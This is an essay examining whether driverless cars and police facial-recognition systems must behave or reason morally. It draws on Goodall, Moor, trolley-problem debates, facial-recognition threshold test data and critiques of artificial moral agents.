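# Why self-driving cars and surveillance systems are said to need moral behaviour, and what would justify the claim

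## What is claimed and what would support it

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. An automated surveillance system monitors a place through cameras or other sensors and picks out people for someone to stop, question or report. For more than a decade philosophers, engineers and regulators have argued that such machines must behave morally. They mean different things by this, and they support it with philosophical argument, opinion surveys, simulations, laboratory tests, crash records or legal duties.

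Two ordinary decisions serve as examples. In the first, a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Its software can keep the car behind the cyclist, squeeze it past within the lane, or move it across the centre line to leave a wide gap. Squeezing past saves the passenger a few seconds at some risk to the cyclist, while crossing the line shifts part of the risk to anyone coming the other way. In the second, a police camera films a shopping street, and software compares every passing face with pictures of wanted people. It finds one fairly close match and must either alert an officer, who may then stop a man who has done nothing, or send no alert and possibly let a wanted man walk on.

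### Three claims

Moral behaviour here means machine conduct that meets moral standards, whatever goes on inside the machine. A car that leaves a cyclist enough room behaves morally in this sense, even if nothing in its software represents the cyclist's rights.

People who say these machines must behave morally may be making any of three claims. The impact claim is that the machine's decisions affect people in morally important ways. The behaviour claim is that the machine's behaviour must meet moral standards beyond working as designed. The reasoning claim is that the machine must itself represent and weigh moral considerations.

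The impact claim is hard to deny for either machine, but the behaviour claim does not follow from it. If the law fixed the gap a car must leave beside a bicycle for every speed and road width, and legislators had weighed everyone's interests properly when they wrote it, a carmaker could say that the car need only work as designed and keep the legal gap. The car's decisions would still affect cyclists. A similar argument applies to surveillance software, which only suggests a match, leaving an officer to compare the two pictures and decide. On this view, moral standards bind the officer, while the software need only match faces at its advertised accuracy. This is open to doubt, because software that selects what the officer sees has already narrowed the officer's choices. But the position is coherent, and it accepts the impact claim in full.

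The behaviour claim can also be true while the reasoning claim is false. Engineers might program the car to leave a metre and a half, and to wait behind the bicycle when it cannot, because they have concluded that they owe cyclists that much. The car would then meet the standard even though its software only measures distances. A police force might likewise set its software so strictly that innocent passers-by of any ethnic group hardly ever trigger an alert, but any resulting fairness would come from a setting that a person chose. The reasoning claim requires software that weighs the cyclist's safety, the oncoming driver's safety and the passenger's time, and decides on the spot which should give way.

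On any of these readings, the "must" is an obligation on people. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that a person may behave well from her own motives, whereas the motivation for a machine to behave ethically comes from its designers, users and regulators. They also separate working out what conduct is right from making sure that the machine does it. A carmaker can succeed at either task and fail at the other, for example by correctly coding an unfair passing rule.

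### Moor's four levels

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines into four kinds that correspond fairly well to the three claims. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. This kind corresponds to the impact claim and includes nearly every machine. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, give the example of a kettle that can burn your hand, and say that the word "agent" makes little sense for something that does not act.

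An implicit ethical agent is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that pays out the right sum does what an honest clerk would do, but it contains no representation of honesty. The behaviour claim requires at least an implicit ethical agent, though one that meets more demanding standards than the cash machine does. As Formosa and Ryan note, nobody disputes that machines should be safe and reliable. People disagree about standards that go further, such as a fair division of risk between cyclists and passengers.

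An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. In his phrase, they act from ethics and not merely according to it, which is what the reasoning claim requires. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example. None of the three claims requires a machine to be a full ethical agent. Moor thinks that full agents are too high an aim for now and that merely implicit ones are too low. His view that implicit agents are too low an aim amounts to a version of the reasoning claim, and it needs its own argument.

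The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is less firm than the scale suggests. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might merely act as if it had principles. Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because that maximises total happiness. They classify it as a simple artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a person's input at the time, and they think engineers could probably build a crude one today. But the car would do the same sums and make the same swerve if its code never mentioned happiness, so good conduct alone cannot show that a machine reasons morally.

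Moor cautions that even if a robot were competent to choose a woman's next meal, she could justifiably prefer to choose it herself. This caution applies even more to surveillance cameras than to self-driving cars. A system might match faces without error, and a town might still have good reason not to install it.

### How driving software and face matching work

Driving software perceives, predicts and plans, repeating these three steps many times a second. It first uses cameras and other sensors to build a model of the car's surroundings, with a label, a position and a speed for each object. It then estimates where each moving object may be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Finally, it generates paths the car could take, scores them and follows the best. Some developers now train a single neural network to get from camera images to a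 path, and for those systems the three steps describe the task rather than separate pieces of code.

Mistakes can occur at every step. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), the transport researcher Noah Goodall notes that the software may misclassify an object, and that even when it identifies a pedestrian correctly, it must estimate whether she is about to step into the road. It must predict as far ahead as the vehicle takes to stop, which he puts at three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded lorry at 100 kilometres an hour. Engineers cannot solve the problem by programming the software to treat every apparent threat as real. A driver who speeds towards a queue and swings into the turning lane at the last moment looks, until then, exactly like a driver about to hit the queue, and a car that dodged every such manoeuvre would itself be dangerous.

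The cyclist's interests enter at the planning step. A much simplified score for a path might be:

cost = a × delay + b × expected harm to the cyclist + c × expected harm to oncoming traffic

Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. The software follows the path with the lowest cost. Perception and prediction supply the probabilities, and the weights a, b and c come from engineers or from a training process they set up. Doubling b would make the car spend more time waiting behind bicycles. A manoeuvre's risk distribution is how it divides expected harm among the people affected, and Goodall holds that any shift of risk from one person to another is an ethical matter.

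Face matching also relies on a score. The software turns the key features of a face into a numerical template, as the Metropolitan Police policy on facial recognition describes. It then compares that template with templates made from stored pictures and scores how alike each pair of faces is. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a stored image, such as one from a doorbell camera, against a database after the event. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of face images of people the operator is looking for. The live system sends an alert when a score exceeds a cut-off called the similarity threshold. An officer then compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

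Such a system can make a false match, which pairs a face with the wrong person, or a missed match, which fails to recognise someone on the watchlist. No threshold removes both errors, because the scores of right and wrong pairs overlap. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that two British police forces use. In his phone-camera test, the highest score for pictures of two different people was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. Five photographs scored only 0.55 to 0.64 against a picture of the same person, because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. Any threshold high enough to reject the wrong pair at 0.653 would also have rejected those five correct matches.

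The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives figures for the trade-off in another product. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used street video in which 401 recruited people walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total. It ran the software against 180,000 watchlist images and estimated the false alert rate for a more realistic list of 18,000.

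| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | Watchlisted people missed | False alerts in the test | False alerts expected with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 48 | 1 in 830 passes |
| 50 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 10.7% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 13.3% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0 | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

On one of the filming days an estimated 38,000 people walked down Oxford Street. With a watchlist of 18,000, a crowd of that size would set off about 46 false alerts at threshold 45 and about two at threshold 60, while the share of wanted people who slip past would rise from 6 to 13 per cent. The length of the list matters too, since every extra image is one more chance of an accidental resemblance: cut the list to a tenth and the false alerts fall to about a tenth. Mansfield found the same exchange in the NEC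 software, which recognised 79 per cent of watchlisted people at a threshold of 0.64 and 94 per cent at 0.56, with false alerts up from none to 1.15 per cent of passes. (Each product has its own scale, so a threshold means little without the name of the software.)

In Britain the police choose the balance, and they must take into account their duty to treat everyone fairly and equally. No law or formal policy sets a particular threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that their software for retrospective searches suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They raised its threshold, then reversed the change the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police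 forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

### Facts, values and three questions

To choose a row, a police force needs both the table and a view about how many innocent people it may stop to find one more wanted person. Every justification of the three claims likewise needs a factual premise, about how things are, and a value premise, about what matters or what people are owed. For example, the factual premise that close passing injures cyclists does not by itself establish what a car must do. Combined with the value premise that nobody may endanger a cyclist to save a passenger a few seconds, it implies that the car must hold back or leave more room.

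The National Physical Laboratory states both premises, so we can see how much its verdict depends on the value premise. It counts the software as equitable if any statistically significant difference between groups is inconsequential for the people affected. Its benchmark comes from the College of Policing, which suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes in most operations. At threshold 50 with 18,000 images, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable. With 1,800 images, the rate falls to about 1 in 3,700 and the verdict changes to equitable. Yet the disparity between groups is as large as before, since white participants had no false alerts at that threshold. Someone who holds that no group should bear many times another's share of mistaken alerts would reject both settings on the same figures. The figures are uncertain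 because the 21 false alerts at threshold 50 came from only ten people, but a bigger test would not settle which standard of fairness is right.

Three questions are therefore worth putting to any kind of support, whether it is an argument, a survey or a crash record.

The factual premise needs evidence from the same kind of system in the same setting. The laboratory's video came from five bright summer days in 2022, the watchlist pictures of the participants were taken on the same day as the video, and no officer checked the alerts. A police force working on a wet November evening with ten-year-old custody photographs cannot take its error rate from the table. It also matters which fact was measured. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported a finding that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people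 than people of other ethnic groups. Essex Police (2026), summarising two studies of its software, wrote that neither had found disproportionate false identification, though both had found disparities in correct identification. These statements are compatible because being correctly recognised more often is different from being mistaken for a suspect more often. An objection to one needs a different value premise from an objection to the other.

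One test of the claim is whether the author states and defends its value premise. A carmaker that cites fewer deaths per kilometre as proof that its cars behave well has assumed that only the overall death rate matters. That may be right, but a cyclist could reasonably object that it also matters who is killed.

Suppose a test shows that one group suffers many more false alerts, and suppose that this is unfair. This supports the behaviour claim, because somebody must raise the threshold, shorten the watchlist or switch the system off. A person can do any of these things, so the result does not support the reasoning claim. That claim also needs the factual premise that no rule or setting which people fix in advance would secure the right conduct. The premise looks weak for face matching, where so much depends on the threshold and the length of the watchlist. It is more open for driving, because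 traffic keeps producing situations that no engineer has listed.

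## The argument that driving software makes moral choices

In 2014, before any company ran taxis with nobody at the wheel, Goodall argued that a car which drives itself has to make moral decisions. His argument has four premises:

1. Driving at any useful speed carries some risk of a crash, even with faultless hardware and perfect sensors.
2. An automated vehicle must therefore decide how much risk to accept and who will bear it.
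3. No human driver can make or check those decisions in the time available.
4. Decisions about how much risk to accept, and who bears it, are moral decisions.

Goodall concludes that the vehicle makes moral decisions and needs some method of making them acceptably. His first three premises are factual. In the fourth, he classifies a question as moral but doesn't state what people owe one another, so he still needs a value premise to support the claim that the vehicle needs moral behaviour. He supplies parts of that premise in his replies to nine criticisms.

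### Rare crashes and other people's fault

According to the first four criticisms, the problem will hardly ever arise. Automated cars will seldom crash, will seldom face a complicated choice when they do, will not be to blame, and will not hit one another.

Goodall answers the first by removing the causes of crashes one at a time. Real cars have hardware failures, software bugs and errors of perception and reasoning. Even a car with none of these, driving among humans, can end up in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, where every possible movement leads to a crash. Its software can only make such states less likely. If there were no human drivers, cars could still hit animals, pedestrians and cyclists. In 2000, American vehicles had 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous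 Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls two crashes that self-driving cars have since had: an experimental Google car caused a collision with a bus in 2016, and an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

There are two answers to the second criticism, that hard choices are extremely rare. Goodall argues that a moral decision arises wherever there is risk, even without a catastrophe. The other answer is that today's fleets drive enough miles to meet rare situations regularly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and they drove over four million miles a week, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about once in a thousand years, while that fleet would meet it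 about every two and a half weeks.

On blame, Goodall replies that avoiding liability is not the same as acting morally, and that a car should protect even people who are at fault for the crash. Suppose a drunk man walks out against the lights. A car behaves badly if it could brake for him but does not because no court would hold its maker liable. This reply contains a value premise, though not everyone would accept it without qualification. Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm think people who recklessly create a danger may fairly bear more of the risk. The two positions are compatible, because a car might favour a careful cyclist over a reckless driver when it cannot protect both, and still have to brake for the reckless driver when braking endangers nobody else.

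The fourth criticism assumes that all cars on the road are automated. Goodall notes that even if every new American car were fully automated, replacing 90 per cent of the fleet would take 30 years.

### People who might decide instead

The fifth criticism is that in a car that still has a driver, the driver would make any moral decision herself. Critics inferred this from American regulators' distinction between level 2 automation, where the driver must be ready to take over without notice, and level 3, where she gets a reasonable warning. Goodall doubted that a driver could make such decisions. In one experiment on an empty test track, a quarter of the people read while the car kept its own lane, even though a researcher was present. Road designers allow a driver between 7 and 14 seconds to perceive and react to something unusual at 100 kilometres an hour, and an emergency may leave much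 less time.

Nobody sits at the wheel of a driverless taxi, so the criticism applies in a different form to the staff who help such cars remotely, as described in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) summarises a letter to Congress in which the company said that these helpers advise the cars but do not drive them or watch over particular ones. According to Waymo, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and a helper answers within seconds. The car can reject the answer, and has usually resolved the matter by itself by then.

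If that description is accurate, no helper could choose what a car should hit. But helpers do deal with slower problems, such as whether to abandon a blocked lane (Futurism, *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*). So the third premise still holds for emergencies and for the continual small adjustments of speed and position that make up most driving, but it fails when the car can stop and ask. There is also some doubt about the company's account. All seven operators that Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. If bad advice can get through, a helper may share responsibility for what the car does, even without steering it.

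The sixth criticism is that human drivers rarely make moral decisions either, so it would be odd to demand them of a machine. Goodall thinks drivers make them often without noticing, for instance when they speed, or when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist room. That seems right. One reason to hold the software to a stricter standard is that an engineer has months to set the weights in a cost formula, while a driver who swerves the wrong way had half a second to think. Another is that every car in the fleet will apply the engineer's choice.

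### Law and least damage

Goodall answers a seventh criticism, that obeying the law may be enough, with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, an early advocate of ethics in car design. A branch has fallen across the lane, and nothing is coming the other way. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line to go round it, but a car programmed to follow the law would wait until somebody cleared the branch. Legislators could add an exception, but they would have to define "obstruction" and "safe" in terms a computer could apply, even though the car can never identify objects with complete certainty. They would then have to do the same for countless other situations.

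Remote helpers weaken the example somewhat, because they can tell the car what to do. But the criticism still fails, since the helper is making the judgement that the traffic code left out. Goodall concedes that the problem would be solved if legislators wrote enough laws to cover the vast majority of moral situations, in a form computers could process. He thought the law in 2014 fell far short of this.

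The eighth criticism is that the software could follow a simpler rule and always minimise damage. Goodall imagines a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two other vehicles, one of which has a higher safety rating. If a person in the highly rated car had a 5 per cent chance of dying in the collision, and a person in the other car 10 per cent, software following the rule would hit the safer car. In every collision of this kind, it would hit the people who had paid for more protection. He thinks that most people would find this unfair. Similarly, software that minimised the cost of damage would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmet makes an expensive brain injury less likely.

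A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that if buyers learned that a good safety rating made a car more likely to be hit, some would stop paying for one, and total harm might rise. Software that accounted for this long-term effect would therefore ignore ratings. That is the result Goodall wants, but arguably for the wrong reason, since the rule would still seem unfair if nobody ever found out about it. People who share that reaction already believe that something besides total harm matters, and the example gives everyone else no other reason to believe it.

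### The overall benefit

Goodall calls the ninth criticism perhaps the strongest. If automated cars will save many lives, then delaying them over any moral scruple means more people die in the meantime.

His first reply, again drawing on Lin, is that a fall in total deaths may leave one group worse off. Suppose automated cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, while deaths among cyclists rise from 10 to 15. The cyclists have a complaint, but it is hard to see how it could justify keeping the cars off the road, which would mean 40 more deaths a year. It supports changing the cars, for example to leave a wider gap beside bicycles, and the company could do that while the fleet keeps running. The ninth criticism is therefore an argument against delay, but not against moral standards that cause no delay.

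The second reply is that the public judges self-driving cars by more than the number of deaths, and that unacceptable behaviour by the cars would lose the technology the trust it needs. Nyholm's chapter describes an episode that supports this. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. After an outcry, he said that people had taken his words out of context. This reply gives carmakers a commercial reason to care what people think, but it does not show that people are right.

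The third reply, that the safety benefits were still speculative, has weakened the most since 2014. No automated vehicle had then driven far enough to prove much. Waymo now claims 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, though Futurism reports that critics dispute the comparison.

### The trolley problem

Much of the public argument has been about unusual emergencies. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway trolley, or tram, whose driver can stay on his track and kill five workmen or steer onto another and kill one. Most people think he may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. The trolley problem, as Nyholm uses the term, is to explain why killing one to save several seems permissible in some cases and wrong in others. Foot's explanation was that the driver must choose between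 killing one and killing five, whereas the surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die.

The trolley case is easily adapted to cars. A driverless car could either continue and kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Researchers have asked millions of people about such dilemmas, and Lin wrote that the trolley case "may now occur in the real world".

Some critics reply that a car will not have to make such choices. Johannes Himmelreich, whose *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) focuses on everyday driving instead, argues that the trolley cases are inconsistent, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, while a car too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Rebecca Davnall argues from the physics of braking and steering that the best response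 to all these dilemmas is for the car to make the best emergency stop it can.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised different objections in a 2016 paper, *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, and Nyholm restates them in his chapter. The first concerns uncertainty. In a trolley case, we know that five people will die if no one acts and that one will die if someone does. The people who program a car have only probabilities to work with, and they do not know how large the harms would be.

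Their second objection concerns responsibility. Teachers usually tell students to set aside the question of whether they would go to prison for diverting the trolley, but nobody can set such questions aside after a real crash. When the Uber car killed Herzberg, questions of responsibility arose at once, and the company offered her family a settlement. Responsibility may also change what the car ought to do. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that one should divert the trolley. He still concludes that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without putting others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed.

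A review by Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, credits Nyholm and Smids with a third objection, that driving is a continuous problem rather than a sudden choice between two options. Goodall had also noticed that a driver faces several layers of decisions, unlike the single decision in the trolley case. Our car behind the cyclist can slow a little, drift slightly left, and revise its plan a moment later. If it ever has to hit someone, earlier choices about speed and distance will have led to that point, and those choices may deserve the most criticism. The novelist Dorothy Allison responded similarly to a puzzle about whom to save with a single lifeboat, asking why nobody had provided more lifeboats.

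### Whether simplified cases isolate a principle

Keeling (2019) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that these objections misunderstand the purpose of the cases. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but we can still learn a good deal about real gases from the law. Similarly, a simplified dilemma can reveal which features of an action matter morally, and those features will also be present in messier situations.

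Keeling gives an example closer to driving. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can either brake, in which case he will slide into the crowd and kill people, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but save them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and therefore that it matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it.

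He deals with uncertainty by separating two parts of a decision. On the standard model,

expected value of an action = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

where each p is the probability of one way things might be (the pedestrian steps out, or she stays on the kerb), and each v is the moral value of what the action would then bring about. Trolley cases help us to settle the values. Uncertainty affects the probabilities, and we cannot calculate an expected value until we know what is valuable.

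We can test this by adding odds to his example. Suppose the skid has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one pedestrian, and blocking it would certainly protect her but carry a 1 in 100 chance of killing the motorcyclist. If killing counts five times as heavily as letting someone die, the weighted risk is 0.05 for blocking and 0.10 for holding back, so the car should block. If killing counts twenty times as heavily, the risk for blocking rises to 0.20, and the car should hold back. The right move therefore depends on how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters, while the original case shows only that it does matter.

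One could try to find the weight by varying the size of the crowd in the version without odds, but that works only if a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone is exactly a hundredth as bad as killing them for certain. Nyholm and Smids would deny that we can assume this, since they hold that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. They have a point, because all drivers impose small risks of death on strangers and hardly anyone objects, though we would object to a driver who knowingly killed a stranger to save time. Physicists can find where the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate by measuring real gases, but moral philosophers who want to check a principle against real driving have only further judgements about cases.

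So Keeling's reply succeeds in defending the use of simplified cases to refute a moral view, but only partly in defending their use to set rules for driving. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the view that only total harm matters, however unlikely the example is. Goodall's two cars are a simplified case of this sort, and his answer to the eighth criticism depends on this method. A rule for a moving car also requires a weight, a view about small risks, and facts about responsibility. For example, if the driverless car had caused the skid by cutting in front of the motorcycle, braking would no longer count as merely allowing harm. Keeling agrees that simplified cases cannot give the whole answer.

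### How far the argument goes

The impact claim needs little more than the first two premises. Even a car that always stays in its lane and brakes hard divides risk between the person in front of it and the driver behind. The first four criticisms, if right, would make the harm smaller or rarer but would not remove it.

The example of the two cars matters more to the behaviour claim than any of the numbered premises. Software that steers into the vehicle with the better rating is working as its designers intended, so if the result is unfair, working as designed is not enough. The claim still depends on the moral judgement that the result is unfair, which someone who cares only about totals will reject. It also depends on the factual premise that traffic law does not already specify acceptable conduct. The example of the branch in the road illustrates this premise, but legislators could in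 principle change the law.

The third premise is too weak to establish the reasoning claim, because Goodall does not say that humans could not make the decisions in advance. He writes that "the vehicle (or the programmer in advance)" must decide how much risk to accept, and he allows that a car might make its moral choices by following explicit pre-programmed instructions. Davnall's emergency stop and Lawlor's ban on risky swerving are such instructions. Keeling distinguishes an account of what makes an action right from a procedure for deciding what to do. He offers simplified cases as a way to develop the account, which would guide the car's designers. He accepts that cars could not work through such cases themselves, partly because they cannot be certain how many people a collision involves.

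Goodall's support for the reasoning claim is a doubt that any set of rules could cover every situation. Computers apply rules literally, so a car that obeyed Asimov's law against harming humans might refuse to brake before a collision because braking would give its passengers whiplash. That is a good objection to the rule, but the formula for passing a cyclist can score a path that no engineer foresaw. If an engineer gave whiplash a small weight and death a large one, the car would brake.

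## Whether the machine itself must reason morally

Goodall's doubt that rules could cover every situation is one of several reasons people have given for building artificial moral agents. These reasons came under attack from van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They announce six reasons but discuss seven under separate headings:

1. Such machines are inevitable.
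2. They would prevent harm.
3. Complex machines need moral competence because nobody can predict what they will do.
4. The public would trust them more.
5. They would refuse to take part in immoral acts.
6. They would reason better than people.
7. Building them would teach us about morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask only whether anyone has given a good reason to build a machine that reasons morally about more than safety, not whether engineers could build one. Formosa and Ryan answer all seven points. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight authors reply separately and often disagree with one another.

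### Moral situations and moral roles

Some machine ethicists argued that robots would inevitably enter places where lives are at stake, such as hospitals and battlefields, and would therefore become moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will enter such places but deny that this makes them moral agents. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, since it could hurt a frail resident. Its handlers train it to be gentle, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, Corti is a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. A mistake could lead to a death, but Corti has not been given a moral role because the operator still decides what to do.

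Police face matching has the same structure, at least in principle, because the software sends an alert and an officer decides whether to approach. A driverless car has no operator who could decide in an emergency. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, objects that Corti is the wrong example, since it only advises. In his view, if a job requires moral agency from a human, automating the whole job means automating its moral part too. He sees three options for cars: forbid them, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them to choose within moral constraints. He prefers the last. Formosa and Ryan also say that only some machines must reason morally. They agree that a toaster need not, and their main example of a machine that must is emergency braking.

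Fossa's argument shows that somebody has to attend to the moral side of driving. But a car could "choose within moral constraints" either by reasoning about them or by obeying limits that people have set. His co-author Alejandro Rosas prefers the second approach. He thinks a car in a trolley-type dilemma should do what the law requires, and that it need only reason about the facts.

To call artificial moral agents inevitable is to predict what people will do. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that people can decline to build or use a machine, just as governments can decline to use landmines. Predictions in this field have been wrong in both directions. Sison and Redín point out that advocates called artificial moral agents imminent in the mid-2000s, but none had appeared fifteen years later. They also thought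 that market pressure for self-driving cars was waning, less than five years before Waymo alone had 3,000 of them. Even a correct prediction would not show that the outcome was good.

*Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, criticises claims that such agents are inevitable for ignoring regulation and public resistance. It nevertheless lists Waymo's cars among the successes that it says show a need for them. The cars support that conclusion only if their software reasons morally, and the review gives no evidence that it does. If they succeed without moral reasoning, their success counts against the need. The review compares ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 and classes one, by Formosa and Ryan, as openly in favour of such agents, two as against and seven as neutral. These counts give some indication of opinion, but a single reviewer chose the papers.

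### Safe machines and moral machines

On preventing harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people already know how to make dangerous machines safer. Lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on someone, lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and chainsaws are kept out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent injuries, engineers should add safety features or limit where people use the machine, and call the result a safe robot. They think calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them, and reduces ethics to preventing injuries when it also covers rights, freedoms and the good life.

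Formosa and Ryan call this a false choice and describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A robot that never pushes anyone into a river may still fail to rescue somebody who falls in. A machine may have to weigh one person's safety against another's. Safety may also conflict with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. Fossa imagines a robot carer that keeps feeding a patient of sound mind after she has decided to stop eating. The robot never injures her and is safe by any ordinary test, but many people would think that it wrongs her.

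The car behind the cyclist is a case of the second kind. Engineers can use a sensor to keep the car from hitting her, but not to determine how much risk to oncoming traffic is acceptable in return for a wider gap. Formosa and Ryan are right that calling the car safe does not settle this, because what is safer for one person is more dangerous for another. Their argument supports the behaviour claim.

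They go further and say that such cases call for an artificial moral agent, because nobody has time to consult a human. This doesn't follow, because engineers can settle the answer in advance, as Goodall allowed.

Adam Poulsen would combine safety features with moral choice and always put safety first. He describes an automated wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, to respect her independence, but takes back control when she is about to hit something. Putting safety first works well there because avoiding a collision is safer for everybody. It doesn't settle what the car should do when it must choose between the cyclist's safety and an oncoming driver's.

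Injury records could show how much harm sensors, guards and limits on use prevent, but whether a machine that injures nobody can still wrong someone is a value judgement.

### Whether an open road can be restricted enough

Advocates of the argument from complexity say that engineers cannot foresee everything a sophisticated machine will do, so the machine needs moral competence to govern its own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people should instead restrict where unpredictable machines operate. They give the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers cannot predict its next move, but none of its moves can hurt anyone.

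A car is much harder to restrict. In a later paper, Robbins proposed fitting an environment around the machine, which he calls envelopment. A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot knock anyone over as a humanoid robot at a sink might. Formosa and Ryan describe his equivalent for cars as special zones that exclude human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians and have signs the software can read in any weather. They object that everybody outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than self-driving cars. They add that a car could still break down in front of another one, or a person or animal could get into a zone.

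The first objection assumes that automated cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary roads, which crash records can test. The second shows that hard cases would remain, though they would be rare and braking would probably resolve most of them. So envelopment could work, but it would mean giving up most of what people want the cars for. A company can keep its cars off fast roads or out of heavy snow, but they are no longer enveloped once they share a street with cyclists. On such a street, restricting use cannot replace a decision about how the car should treat the people around it.

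Poulsen and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether a machine that reasons morally would handle unforeseen situations better than one that follows fixed limits. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build programs that apply ethical principles, report that a principle learned from ethicists' judgements has guided their machines well in situations nobody anticipated. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, thinks that complexity does not especially justify giving a robot moral reasoning, because every robot is somewhat unpredictable in an unpredictable world. He would demand tougher checks on a robot that reasoned morally than on one that did not.

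The Andersons' evidence comes from their own projects, such as an assistant for elderly people, and may not apply to traffic. A fair test would put both kinds of driving software through the same unrehearsed situations and have the results assessed by judges who did not know which was which. The judges would first have to agree on what counts as good conduct. The Andersons, two leading advocates of machine ethics, say that machines should not act on their own where there is no consensus about right conduct. Applied strictly, this would keep driverless cars off any road where they might have to choose whom to hit, which is close to the restricted use their critics demand.

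### Trust and misuse

Public trust in a car may not depend on whether it reasons morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that the public often accepts things that are not acceptable, such as covert tracking by phones. They also ask whom or what the public should trust. If it is the algorithm, companies should open it to scrutiny; if it is the designers, they need a code of conduct; and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates. A company could take all of these steps for a car that only follows rules.

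Formosa and Ryan largely concede the point. Trust can mean relying on something predictable or understanding why someone acts as they do, and moral reasoning may reduce the first kind while increasing the second. An ordinary bomb predictably explodes, whereas a weapon that holds back when it detects a child is harder to predict, even if it behaves better. A cyclist might prefer a car that always leaves her a metre and a half to one that reassesses her safety at every bend.

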